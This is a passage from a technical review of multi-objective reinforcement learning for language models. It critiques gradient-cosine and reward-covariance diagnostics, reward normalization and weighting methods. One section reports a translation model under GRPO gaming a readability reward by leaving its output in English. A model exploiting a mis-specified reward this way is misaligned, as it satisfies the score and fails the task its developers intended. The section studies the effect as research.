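A third set of measurements involves only one reward. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed a separate gradient for each *prompt* in a batch, then the cosine between each pair of gradients. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine. They also made one update with each batch and measured how much it improved the model's fit to a fixed validation set. Batches with many negative pairs tended to give smaller improvements, and some made the fit worse.

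Unrelated gradient directions would have negative cosines half the time, so 46.5% is close to chance. The standard error would be about two percentage points even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, because each prompt appears in several pairs. Many of these conflicts may therefore come from noisy gradients rather than from prompts that need incompatible changes.

The published cosines disagree partly because they compare different things:

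| Source | What the authors compared | Cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and Jiang | Gradients of different objectives | Mostly non-negative, drifting to zero |
| Fang and colleagues | Gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness | About 0.7, falling to between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | Gradients of different prompts, one reward | Negative for 46.5% of pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Total weight changes from separate runs on different tasks | About 0.00001 |

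The kind of reward probably explains some of the difference between the first two rows. A learned reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so its reward always distinguishes between rollouts. A 0/1 reward stops distinguishing between them once every rollout for a prompt earns a 1.

### How noise hides alignment

A gradient estimated from a few hundred rollouts is the true gradient plus sampling noise. Noise makes the estimate longer, which lowers the cosine even if the true gradients agree. Write $\nu_i$ for the squared norm of the noise divided by that of the true gradient. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, the measured cosine is about

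$$\frac{\cos(g_1,g_2)}{\sqrt{(1+\nu_1)(1+\nu_2)}}.$$

If the true cosine is 0.8 and the noise in each gradient has nine times the squared norm of the signal, the measured cosine would be 0.8/10, or 0.08, so two strongly aligned objectives would look almost orthogonal.

Noise on that scale is plausible. Cosines between prompts, like those that Guo and colleagues measured, offer a way to estimate it. If single-prompt gradients for one objective are equally long and have an average cosine of $\bar c$, then averaging $B$ of them leaves a noise ratio of

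$$\nu=\frac{1-\bar c}{B\,\bar c}.$$

Lu and Jiang's experiments used batches of 32 prompts. At that size, a ratio of nine corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.0035 between prompts. An average that low would not be surprising when nearly half of the pairs have negative cosines.

The ratio gets worse as an objective approaches its maximum. Lu and Jiang's joint runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base ended with a clarity score of 0.99. If training rollouts score equally well and each prompt has eight, all eight earn the clarity reward 92% of the time, which makes their advantages zero. In a batch of 32 prompts, only two or three then contribute to the clarity gradient. The cosines should therefore drift towards zero as objectives saturate, whether or not the underlying relationship between the objectives has changed.

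#### Shared rollouts correlate the noise

The procedure uses the same rollouts for every objective, so the noise in the estimates is not independent. If one unusual rollout scores well on both accuracy and clarity, it pulls both gradients in the same direction. For $N$ independent rollouts, the expected inner product is

$$\mathbb{E}\langle\hat g_1,\hat g_2\rangle=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\langle g_1,g_2\rangle+\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_1A_2\,\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big].$$

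The first term, which the measurement is meant to capture, comes from pairs of different rollouts. The second comes from pairing each rollout with itself, and it is proportional to the covariance of the two rewards if the rollouts' log-probability gradients are about equally long. When noise dominates, the measured cosine therefore approaches the correlation of the rewards, which anyone can calculate from the training logs without a backward pass.

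If the two estimates have the same noise ratio $\nu$ and their noise has correlation $\rho$, the measured cosine is about $(\cos+\nu\rho)/(1+\nu)$. The next table uses $\nu = 9$.

| True cosine | Correlation of the noise | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

In the last row, two objectives with clearly opposed gradients appear mildly aligned. The shared box probably makes the accuracy and clarity rewards positively correlated, at least early in training. This could produce some of the non-negative cosines.

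Splitting the rollouts into two halves, $a$ and $b$, removes most of the bias. The program computes each objective's gradient on each half and multiplies only gradients from different halves:

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)\approx\frac{\langle\hat g_1^{\,a},\hat g_2^{\,b}\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle\hat g_1^{\,a},\hat g_1^{\,b}\rangle\,\langle\hat g_2^{\,a},\hat g_2^{\,b}\rangle}}.$$

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so it cancels on average in every inner product, including those used in place of the squared norms. If an objective has almost no signal left, the expression under the root may be near zero or negative, which means there is no reliable direction to compare. Neither Lu and Jiang nor Fang and colleagues report such a correction.

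### How accuracy can fall without opposed gradients

If the measured cosines are accurate and no two objectives oppose each other, a small enough plain gradient step on any positively weighted sum of the objectives cannot lower any of them. Accuracy still fell on the Qwen2.5 models, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

The steps may have been too large. Lu and Jiang prove that a step of size $\eta$ in direction $d$ changes objective $m$ by at least

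$$\eta\,\langle\nabla V_m,d\rangle-\tfrac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\|d\|^2,$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the objective's gradient can change from one point to another. The first term is proportional to the cosine between the objective's gradient and the step, while the second doesn't depend on the cosine at all. If that cosine drifts from 0.5 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the largest step that is guaranteed to be safe shrinks to a tenth of its former size. Lu and Jiang kept the learning rate constant. Noise makes this worse, since it lengthens $d$ without adding to the useful first term.

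#### The optimizer takes a different step

Most training programs pass the gradient to Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as parameters with large ones. This can turn a step that helps an objective into one that harms it. Consider a model with only two parameters:

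| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Change in accuracy per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy's gradient | 0.5 | −0.6 | |
| Brevity's gradient | 1.5 | 0.7 | |
| Plain step on the sum | 2.0 | 0.1 | +0.94 |
| Adam's first step | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |

The two gradients have a cosine of +0.26, and a plain gradient step on their sum raises accuracy. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry, so it moves both parameters equally far, and accuracy falls. Adam's later steps also include gradients from earlier rounds, when the policy was different. Fang and colleagues note that the first-order guarantee for their method applies to the gradient before AdamW processes it.

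A more direct diagnostic would be the inner product of each objective's gradient with the optimizer's actual parameter update. This would predict the update's effect on each objective and require no more backward passes than the cosines do.

#### Layers that disagree

The gradients of two objectives can align in some layers of a language model and oppose each other in others. The cosine over all parameters is a weighted sum of the cosines in each layer, and layers with long gradients get the most weight. If the cosine is +0.6 in the lower half of the network and −0.6 in the upper half, and the gradients are equally long in every layer, the overall cosine is zero.

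For a plain gradient step, the two halves do cancel, because the help from one offsets the harm from the other. With Adam they may not, since Adam can enlarge the step in one half relative to the other. Measuring only some of the layers is also risky. In this example, it would give a cosine of +0.6 or −0.6, depending on the half. Lu and colleagues used only layers 10 to 25 of Qwen3-8B, 16 of its 36 layers, to save computation. They chose the middle layers because earlier research suggests these hold the most abstract and general knowledge. That is a reasonable choice, but the cosine could still be different in the other 20 layers.

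#### Training problems and test problems

The gradients come from training problems, but Lu and Jiang measured the fall in accuracy on held-out problems. The cosines can therefore stay positive even if a step raises accuracy on the training problems and lowers it on the held-out ones. Comparing the joint update with accuracy's gradient on held-out problems would show whether this happened. Overfitting can explain only part of the decline, however, as the accuracy-only runs showed.

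### The influence score and brevity's weight

Lu and colleagues use gradient inner products to set the reward weights during training. Their goal at each step is to raise the plain sum of all objectives as much as possible. A small step along $\sum_i w_i\nabla V_i$ raises that sum by $\eta\sum_i w_iI_i$, where

$$I_i=\Big\langle\nabla V_i,\sum_k\nabla V_k\Big\rangle=\|\nabla V_i\|^2+\sum_{k\neq i}\langle\nabla V_i,\nabla V_k\rangle .$$

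$I_i$ is called the influence of objective $i$. After each batch, the program multiplies the weight $w_i$ by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight toward objectives with above-average influence. The constant $\mu$ controls how fast the weights can change.

All three weights started at about a third. On Qwen3-8B, brevity's weight quickly dropped to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that the model learns brevity quickly and then needs less effort to maintain it. The other is that accuracy and clarity push the model in the same direction while brevity works orthogonally to them, which is also how they interpreted the KL divergences.

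The weights cannot show whether gradients are orthogonal, because each objective's score includes the squared norm of its own gradient. An objective with a short gradient gets a low score whatever the gradient's direction. In the three invented cases in the next table, the gradients of accuracy and clarity each have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8.

| Brevity's gradient | Accuracy's and clarity's score (each) | Brevity's score | Brevity's weight |
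|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.3, cosine 0.9 with both | 2.07 | 0.63 | Falls |
| Length 1, orthogonal to both | 1.80 | 1.00 | Falls |
| Length 2, cosine −0.3 with both | 1.20 | 2.80 | Rises |

The weight on brevity falls when its gradient is almost perfectly aligned with those of the other two objectives, and rises when its gradient opposes theirs and has a large enough norm. Brevity can therefore have a weight of 0.2 whether its gradient is aligned with the others, orthogonal to them or in conflict with them.

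A small gradient is the more likely explanation for the brevity result. When responses shorten quickly, the running average that sets the target lags behind, so nearly every rollout is shorter than the target and the reward no longer distinguishes between them. This supports Lu and colleagues' first explanation and makes the second unnecessary. They could test the first by reporting the squared norm and the inner products separately, since their program already computes the gradients needed for both.

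Sampling noise shrinks the cosine but inflates the score, because it increases the measured squared norm. An objective can therefore gain weight because its gradient is noisy. With a noise ratio of nine, 90% of the measured squared norm is noise.

Lu and colleagues took these measurements with clipping practically switched off, and they report that training also went better this way. In a run with ordinary clipping, the same inner products would describe a slightly different update from the one actually made. This limits how far the result carries over to other runs.

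### Orthogonal weight changes that still transfer

A developer can also compare finished models instead of gradients. Subtracting the starting weights from the trained weights gives a run's total change, $\Delta W$, and the cosine between two runs' changes is computed in the same way as the cosine between two gradients. Zhu and colleagues report cosines near 0.00001 between the weight changes from four separately trained tasks. They take this near-orthogonality to explain why reinforcement learning on one task leaves the others intact.

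But training on mathematics raised the science score by 7.6 points, and training on logic raised it by 6.1 points. Orthogonal weight changes therefore do not mean that training on one task has no effect on another.

The effect of mathematics training on science depends, to first order, on $\langle\nabla V_{\text{science}},\Delta W_{\text{maths}}\rangle$. The cosine between the two weight changes depends instead on $\langle\Delta W_{\text{science}},\Delta W_{\text{maths}}\rangle$, which can differ greatly from the first quantity when there is more than one way to improve. Suppose increasing either of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, makes a model more likely to finish its answer, and the scores on both tasks depend only on $a+b$. If one run increases only $a$ and the other increases only $b$ by the same amount, their weight changes are orthogonal, yet the two runs improve both tasks equally.

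#### Could LoRA produce the near-zero values?

Something like this can happen with LoRA, which Zhu and colleagues used for these runs. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. In the standard setup, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. At first, training changes almost only $B$, so the total change stays within the few directions that the random $A$ covers.

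Suppose two runs have identical gradients but different random starts for $A$. Each run's early weight changes reflect only the part of the gradient that lies along its own $r$ random directions. If the weight matrix has width $n$, the expected cosine between the two runs' early changes is about $r/n$. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in which $n$ is 1,536 for most matrices, so with $r=16$ the cosine would be about 0.01. Different initializations could therefore make even two runs on the same task look nearly orthogonal.

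Separate random starts for $A$ would not be enough to produce a cosine of 0.00001, which is a thousand times smaller than they would give alone. The gradients would also need a cosine of only about 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning provides further evidence against LoRA as the whole explanation, because those runs also used LoRA and their weight changes had absolute cosines between about 0.1 and 1. With separate random starts, cosines close to 1 would be hard to obtain unless training moved $A$ far from its initial value. Training may have done so, since the supervised weight changes were more than 200 times as large (an average norm of 7.4, compared with 0.03). Repeating the reinforcement learning runs with the same initial $A$ for every task, and then running one task twice with different initial values of $A$, would settle the question.

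Two unrelated random vectors with 1.5 billion entries also have a very small cosine, typically about 0.00003 in magnitude. The reported figure is no larger, so it is consistent with weight changes that have no measurable relationship. Because gradients are noisy, random movement may make up most of each change and hide a smaller common part. Two runs on the same task with different random seeds would provide a baseline here too.

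#### Small inner products are not small cosines

Zhu and colleagues support their account with a theorem. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of rollouts, so the part of the log-probability gradient that all the rollouts share drops out of the update, leaving only the differences between them. If $V_i$ bounds the typical size of those differences on task $i$, the expected inner product of the gradients for tasks $i$ and $j$ is at most $V_iV_j$. The corresponding bound for supervised fine-tuning uses the full size of the gradients. They measured this size at roughly 7, while the differences in reinforcement learning were about 0.01.

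The bound explains why reinforcement learning gradients are small but not why they would be orthogonal. The inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so small gradients have a small inner product even when they point in the same direction. For example, two identical gradients of length 0.01 have an inner product of 0.0001 and a cosine of 1. Adam also removes most of the effect of the gradients' overall size, so small gradients don't necessarily produce small steps.

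The 7.6-point gain may overstate how much the tasks help each other. In a later experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, then added together the weight changes from separate runs on each task. The model scored 48.0% on science with the changes from all four tasks, but 37.5% with only those from mathematics, logic and coding, which is 2.6 points above the untrained model. Adding the changes may have weakened the transfer, or the gain from mathematics may depend on the training setup. Testing the full-weight mathematics-only model on science would help distinguish these explanations.

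## Reward covariance and reward scale in sampled responses

Comparing rewards takes much less compute than comparing gradients, because ordinary training already scores every rollout on every objective. Under the covariance law, those scores are enough to predict which objectives a small step will raise or lower. In Lu and Jiang's runs, however, the objectives that fell still had a positive average covariance with the combined score.

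### Covariance for a single prompt

Suppose a model gives four responses to one problem, and the combined score is the average of accuracy, clarity and brevity. The first response is correct but long and unstructured. The second is correct and clear but long. The other two are clear and short but wrong.

| Accuracy | Combined score | Accuracy minus its mean | Score minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
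| 1 | 0.33 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.08 | +0.042 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.50 | +0.08 | −0.042 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.50 | +0.08 | −0.042 |

The covariance is the average of the last column, −0.042. (Dividing the total by three instead of four gives the unbiased estimate, −0.056.) A small idealized step on this prompt therefore lowers accuracy. The same calculation gives +0.063 for clarity and +0.042 for brevity, so both rise.

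A single rollout can change the result: if the first response had also been clear, all four scores would be equal and every covariance would be zero. Correlations estimated from small samples are just as sensitive. For normally distributed rewards, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* puts the variance of a sample correlation at no more than one divided by the number of rollouts, but adds that the variance can be several times larger for 0/1 rewards that are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Even without that increase, a correlation near zero estimated from 32 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.18. Lu and Jiang reduce the noise by averaging the within-prompt covariances over many prompts and training steps.

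### How pooling prompts can reverse the sign

An earlier example showed that pooling all prompts can create a covariance that does not exist within any of them. The pooled value has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pooled}}(r_1,r_2)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2\mid x)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\bar r_1(x),\,\bar r_2(x)\big),$$

where $\bar r_i(x)$ is the average of reward $i$ on prompt $x$. The first part compares responses to the same problem, which are the ones that training plays off against each other. The second compares problems. It is positive for accuracy and brevity if the model tends to answer easy problems both correctly and briefly.

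In the next example, which is invented, the second part is large enough to reverse the sign.

| Problem | Rollouts | Correct | Short | Correct and short | Covariance of accuracy and brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | −0.031 |
| Hard | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.031 |
| Both, pooled | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 | +0.063 |

On both problems, long answers are correct more often than short ones. But in the pooled sample, five of the eight short answers are correct, compared with three of the eight long ones. A developer who looked at the pooled value would expect a brevity reward to help accuracy, although it works against accuracy on each problem.

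### Are correct answers shorter?

In measurements of real models, the correlation mostly has the same sign with and without pooling across questions. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 responses per question from ten reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy before computing the correlation, and left out questions that a model always or never got right. Shorter working went with more correct answers for most models, on both mathematics and science questions. This relation was most consistent on hard mathematics questions. On easier ones, some models did better with longer working.

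Correct and incorrect responses to the same problem can differ greatly in length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared them for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the smaller model and 5,910 for the larger.

Harder questions also tend to get longer and less accurate responses, so pooling here exaggerates the relation without reversing it. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring a reversal in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*. Across questions, length and accuracy were negatively correlated for both of their models on both problem sets, with correlations from −0.16 to −0.72. They then ranked ten responses to each question by length. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy rose with length up to the second- or fourth-shortest response and then fell, so among the shortest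 responses the relation within a question was the opposite of the pooled one. In the fourth combination, the shortest response was the most accurate.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also found a peak at moderate length on questions a model solves only some of the time. On the hardest questions, which the model already failed, shortening its reasoning made little difference.

These results are weak evidence about a model that already writes 100-token solutions. The reasoning models wrote thousands of tokens, and some of their long responses were probably wrong only because they reached the token limit. Su and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and incorrect responses to the MATH problems averaged more than 6,000. Feng and colleagues also found that the share of abandoned steps predicted errors better than length did. A brevity reward could therefore raise accuracy while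 it removes dead ends, then lower it once it removes necessary reasoning. The covariance of accuracy and brevity would then change sign during training, so a measurement taken at the start could be misleading later.

### How well covariance predicted test scores

For each objective, Lu and Jiang report its average within-prompt covariance with the combined score and the share of prompts on which that covariance was negative. The table shows results with equal weights. The IFEval row is an average over three seeds, and the other rows are from single runs.

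| Objective | Average covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval helpfulness | +0.0003 | 42% | −0.04 |
| MBPP pass rate | +0.0081 | 0% | −0.14 |
| XSum coverage | +0.0004 | 2% | −0.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | −0.0001 | 29% | +0.33 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | 0.0000 | 44% | 0.00 |
| XSum faithfulness | +0.0030 | 0% | +0.64 |
| GSM8K accuracy | +0.0144 | 0% | +0.77 |

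Lu and Jiang present IFEval helpfulness as the law's successful prediction. Of the three IFEval objectives, helpfulness had the most prompts with a negative covariance, and it was the only one besides brevity to decline. But the law is about the average covariance, which was slightly positive, so it predicted a small rise.

Neither statistic identified the larger declines. Almost no prompts had a negative covariance for the MBPP pass rate, XSum coverage, or MATH-500 accuracy, the last of which fell well below its peak. Both statistics also gave a false alarm for helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, which nearly doubled even though its average covariance was negative and 29% of prompts had a negative covariance.

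The share of prompts with a negative covariance is a poor statistic because it ignores the size of the covariances. If a reward is unrelated to the combined score, sampling noise will make about half of its estimated covariances negative. This probably explains why 44% of prompts had a negative covariance for harmlessness, whose score hardly varied. The 42% for IFEval helpfulness may also reflect little more than a weak relation.

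The size of the covariance did track progress within some runs. On GSM8K, it averaged 0.057 while accuracy was climbing and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off. But on MBPP, it averaged 0.008 while the pass rate was falling, so a covariance this small can accompany either a plateau or a decline.

### Why scores fell despite positive covariance

Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to the law being local, meaning it describes one update, not a whole run. That is a good reason not to forecast the end of a run from its first covariance, but it doesn't explain these misses, because Lu and Jiang measured the covariance throughout training. If every update had followed the law, many small rises on the training problems would have added up to a large one. So either individual updates often departed from the law, or scores rose on the training problems and fell on the test problems. Comparing the covariances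 with the training rewards would show which happened, but Lu and Jiang report only test scores.

For MBPP, the covariance gave no warning for a simpler reason. The run used two 0/1 rewards with equal weights, and as in the earlier case of two such rewards, the covariance of the pass rate with the combined score cannot be negative in any group of rollouts. The MATH-500 runs came close to the same situation. Once nearly all responses are clear and short, a correct response scores about a third of a point more than a wrong one, so accuracy has a positive covariance with the combined score even while accuracy is falling.

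In both cases the positive value comes from the reward's own variance, $w_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)$, and some of that variance may be due to chance. For example, one summary may happen to share more words with the XSum reference than another. A model cannot easily learn to produce such chance matches, but it can easily learn to write less. If it does, it behaves like the earlier policy with a single parameter for length, and coverage falls despite the positive covariance. A more cautious diagnostic would also include $\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\,s-w_mr_m)$, which leaves out the reward's own variance. For MBPP this is half the covariance between passing and brevity, which can be positive or negative.

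Learning can also carry over between prompts. On a problem where every rollout is wrong, accuracy has zero covariance with brevity, but the brevity reward still shortens the responses. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. Learning to give shorter responses on such problems could then lower the model's accuracy on problems that need more working. No within-prompt covariance would be negative, because the harm would occur on a different prompt from the one that caused it.

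### Losing influence through scale

An objective can miss out on improvement even if nothing opposes it, because the other rewards vary more. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a reward and the advantage that GRPO computes from the sum of all rewards. With many rollouts,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_s}.$$

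For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, this gives 0.20 and 0.98. The smaller reward has a positive covariance with the score, so it still rises under an idealized step, but only a fifth as fast as it would alone. It would fall if its correlation with the larger reward were below −0.2, whereas the larger reward would rise at any correlation.

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which is also the first step of GDPO. Ichihara and colleagues illustrate the difference with three outputs:

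| First reward | Second reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.26 | −0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.07 | +0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | +1.19 | −0.16 |

The table gives corrected GRPO values because those printed in the paper do not follow from its mean and standard deviation. GRPO ranks the third output first because the first reward varies over a much wider range. When each reward is normalized separately, the second output ranks first because it does reasonably well on both.

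#### Translations that stopped being Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a reference. The other was jReadability, which gives higher scores to Japanese text that is easier to read, and it varied more than BLEURT. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model left the text in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly, readability to 0.69 and BLEURT to 0.66.

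The same thing happened in translation into Chinese. The share of outputs in another language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% under GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward did no better, at 70.7%. So the main problem was adding rewards with different spreads rather than normalizing their sum.

GRPO optimized its reward as specified. It raised the sum of the two Japanese scores from 1.32 to 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO. The readability measures were also easy to exploit. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese output, the share of such output fell to 1.2% even with GRPO. The flaw was in the reward itself, and unequal variance made it much more damaging.

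#### What separate normalization restores

In the GDPO example from the first section, GRPO reinforced the better of two rollouts equally whether it led on one reward or on both. Normalizing each reward separately gives advantages of ±0.71 for a lead on one reward and ±1.41 for a lead on both. The ranking within the group is the same, but a prompt where one response is both correct and short counts twice as much as a prompt where it is only shorter.

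With equal weights, Liu and colleagues' method can't distinguish between three rollouts that each total 1, with first rewards of (1, 1, 0) and second rewards of (0, 0, 1), although they say it can. The second reward is one minus the first, so the normalized values are opposites and add up to zero for each rollout, as under GRPO.

Even when rewards are normalized separately and weighted equally, positively correlated rewards have more influence on the summed advantage. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows that the covariance of the summed advantage with normalized reward $k$ is $w_k+\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\rho_{jk}$, where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$. If accuracy and clarity have a correlation of 0.8, brevity is uncorrelated with both, and all weights are 1, the covariance is 1.8 for accuracy and for clarity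 but only 1 for brevity, even though none of the rewards opposes another.

### Objectives that are nearly mastered

When nearly every response earns a 0/1 reward, that reward rarely distinguishes between them. This probably happened with the clarity reward late in the joint runs. If every response in a group earns the reward, or none does, its covariance with any other reward is zero in that group.

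But separate normalization gives heavy weight to any difference that remains. A single failure among eight rollouts gets an advantage of −2.47 on that reward, while a failure in an evenly split group gets −0.94. The effect is stronger for continuous scores, which rarely tie. Format scores between 0.98 and 1.00 have the same spread after normalization as accuracy scores between 0 and 1. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an objective near its maximum can therefore keep a large influence on training, reducing the influence of harder objectives with more room to improve. In their illustration, GDPO ranks a less correct response above a more correct one because of small differences in format.

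Liu and colleagues found a related problem at the other end of training. When one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it, and even a large difference in weights may not prevent this.

### Reward consistency in preference pairs

Some training methods learn from pairs of responses in which a person or a reward model has marked one as better. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models to define the corresponding diagnostic, *reward consistency*. A pair is consistent if the preferred response scores at least as high as the other on every objective.

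This is closely related to covariance. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently for the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1(y)-r_1(y'))\,(r_2(y)-r_2(y'))\big].$$

With two objectives, consistent pairs add positive or zero terms to this average, and pairs that the objectives rank in opposite orders add negative terms. The share of pairs that two reward models rank in the same order doesn't depend on the size of the reward differences, so unequal scales don't affect it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured this share on responses from a model that had not yet trained on either objective. On a summarization task, reward models for summary quality and faithfulness agreed on 43.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

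Xu and colleagues prove that a pair of responses reduces conflict exactly when it is consistent. Training on consistent pairs improved helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 23.07% compared with training on the original dataset. Consistent pairs become harder to find as objectives are added. *STAGE* (2026) applied the consistency condition to 15 preferences, with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Strict filtering and some sampling constraints left fewer than 2,000 training examples. If the preferences had been unrelated, all 15 would have agreed on only one pair in 16,384.

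The filter can also remove useful training pairs. When the objectives are accuracy and brevity, it discards every pair that contains a long correct answer and a short wrong one. In all the remaining pairs that differ in length, the shorter response is preferred, so the model never trains on an example in which a longer response is preferred because it is correct.

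## Interventions: does acting on the diagnosis help?

Measurements during training can show that accuracy drops while gradients oppose each other or while a reward term's covariance with the combined score is low, but they can't show that either condition causes the drop. Changing the update is a stronger test. If opposed gradients cause interference, removing the opposition should reduce the interference. If low covariance is the cause, raising the covariance should help.

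The results are hard to interpret because these methods also change how much each reward counts. For example, if two gradients have lengths of 1 and 3 and a cosine of −0.3, PCGrad removes their opposing parts and produces the update $1.9\,g_1+1.1\,g_2$. A developer could get the same direction without knowing about the conflict by raising the weight on objective 1 from 50% to about 63%. Better scores under PCGrad could therefore mean that the conflict was harmful, or just that the original weights were poor. To distinguish these explanations, a study has to measure how often the gradients conflicted and compare the method with well-chosen fixed weights.

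A failed intervention doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either. Sampling noise may have made the gradient estimates inaccurate, or Adam may have turned a conflict-free gradient into a step that harms one of the objectives.

### Nine ways to combine the rewards

Lu and Jiang compared nine scalarization algorithms on their three mathematics rewards. Five of them work on the rewards. These are a sum with equal weights, the dynamic weighting of Lu and colleagues, and three others:

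- The Lagrangian method maximizes accuracy and adds weight to clarity or brevity while either is below a target of 0.9.
- Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization shifts weight towards objectives that are far below their own best value so far.
- PAMA approximates a gradient method using rewards alone.

The other four algorithms set the weights as follows:

| Algorithm | How it sets the weights | Uses the angles between gradients |
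|---|---|---|
| MGDA | Makes the combined gradient as short as possible | Yes |
| Nash-MTL | Makes each weight inversely proportional to the objective's predicted gain | Yes |
| GradNorm | Brings the lengths of the weighted gradients to targets that depend on each objective's progress | No |
| FAMO | Evens out how fast the objectives' losses fall | No |

So only MGDA and Nash-MTL respond to opposed gradients.

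On the two Qwen2.5 models, eight of the nine algorithms lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy. The exception, PAMA, hardly learned anything. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the four gradient algorithms avoided the fall in accuracy that occurred with equal weights. Dynamic weighting, the Lagrangian method and Tchebycheff scalarization also avoided it, so separate gradients were not necessary. Each of these results comes from a single run.

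MGDA is the most informative case. It uses the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the objectives' gradients. Unless that vector is zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective, so the measured gradients show no conflict in that direction. Yet MGDA had the largest drop in accuracy of all the methods. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell by 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights.

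A likely reason is that MGDA gives the most weight to the shortest gradient, a weakness that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. If accuracy's gradient has length 1, clarity's has length 0.2, and the two are orthogonal, MGDA gives clarity 96% of the weight and accuracy 4%. Clarity's gradient becomes short once nearly every response is clear, so late in training MGDA would mostly optimize an objective that has almost no room to improve. The combined gradient is also short, but Adam largely compensates for this, so the step is about the usual size.

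Lu and Jiang had measured few negative cosines on these models, so the algorithms may have had little opposition to remove. The algorithms' failure fits the view that something other than opposition lowers accuracy, but it doesn't prove it, since noise that masks a conflict in the cosine would also mask it in the gradients MGDA uses.

The IFEval comparison, where the helpfulness and brevity rewards pull response length in opposite directions, is more reliable because it averages over three seeds.

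| Method | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Dynamic weighting | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| Fixed weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

MGDA improved both conflicting objectives, helpfulness and brevity, but lowered instruction following. The fixed weights in the last row achieved nearly the same helpfulness and brevity while keeping instruction following 0.07 higher than MGDA did. No gradient algorithm beat equal weights on instruction following. Nash-MTL was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.31 across seeds for helpfulness.

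### Raising a weight when covariance is low

Lu and Jiang designed their own method, COVER, around the covariance law. After each batch, the program computes the within-prompt covariance between each reward and the advantage that enters the update after clipping. It keeps a moving average $\bar c_m$ of this covariance and compares it with a target $c_m^*$. If the average is below the target, the weight $w_m$ goes up:

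$$\log w_m\;\leftarrow\;\log w_m+0.05\,\max\big(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m\big).$$

A weight never decreases, although its share of the total can shrink. COVER doesn't require separate gradients, so it adds almost no computation to training.

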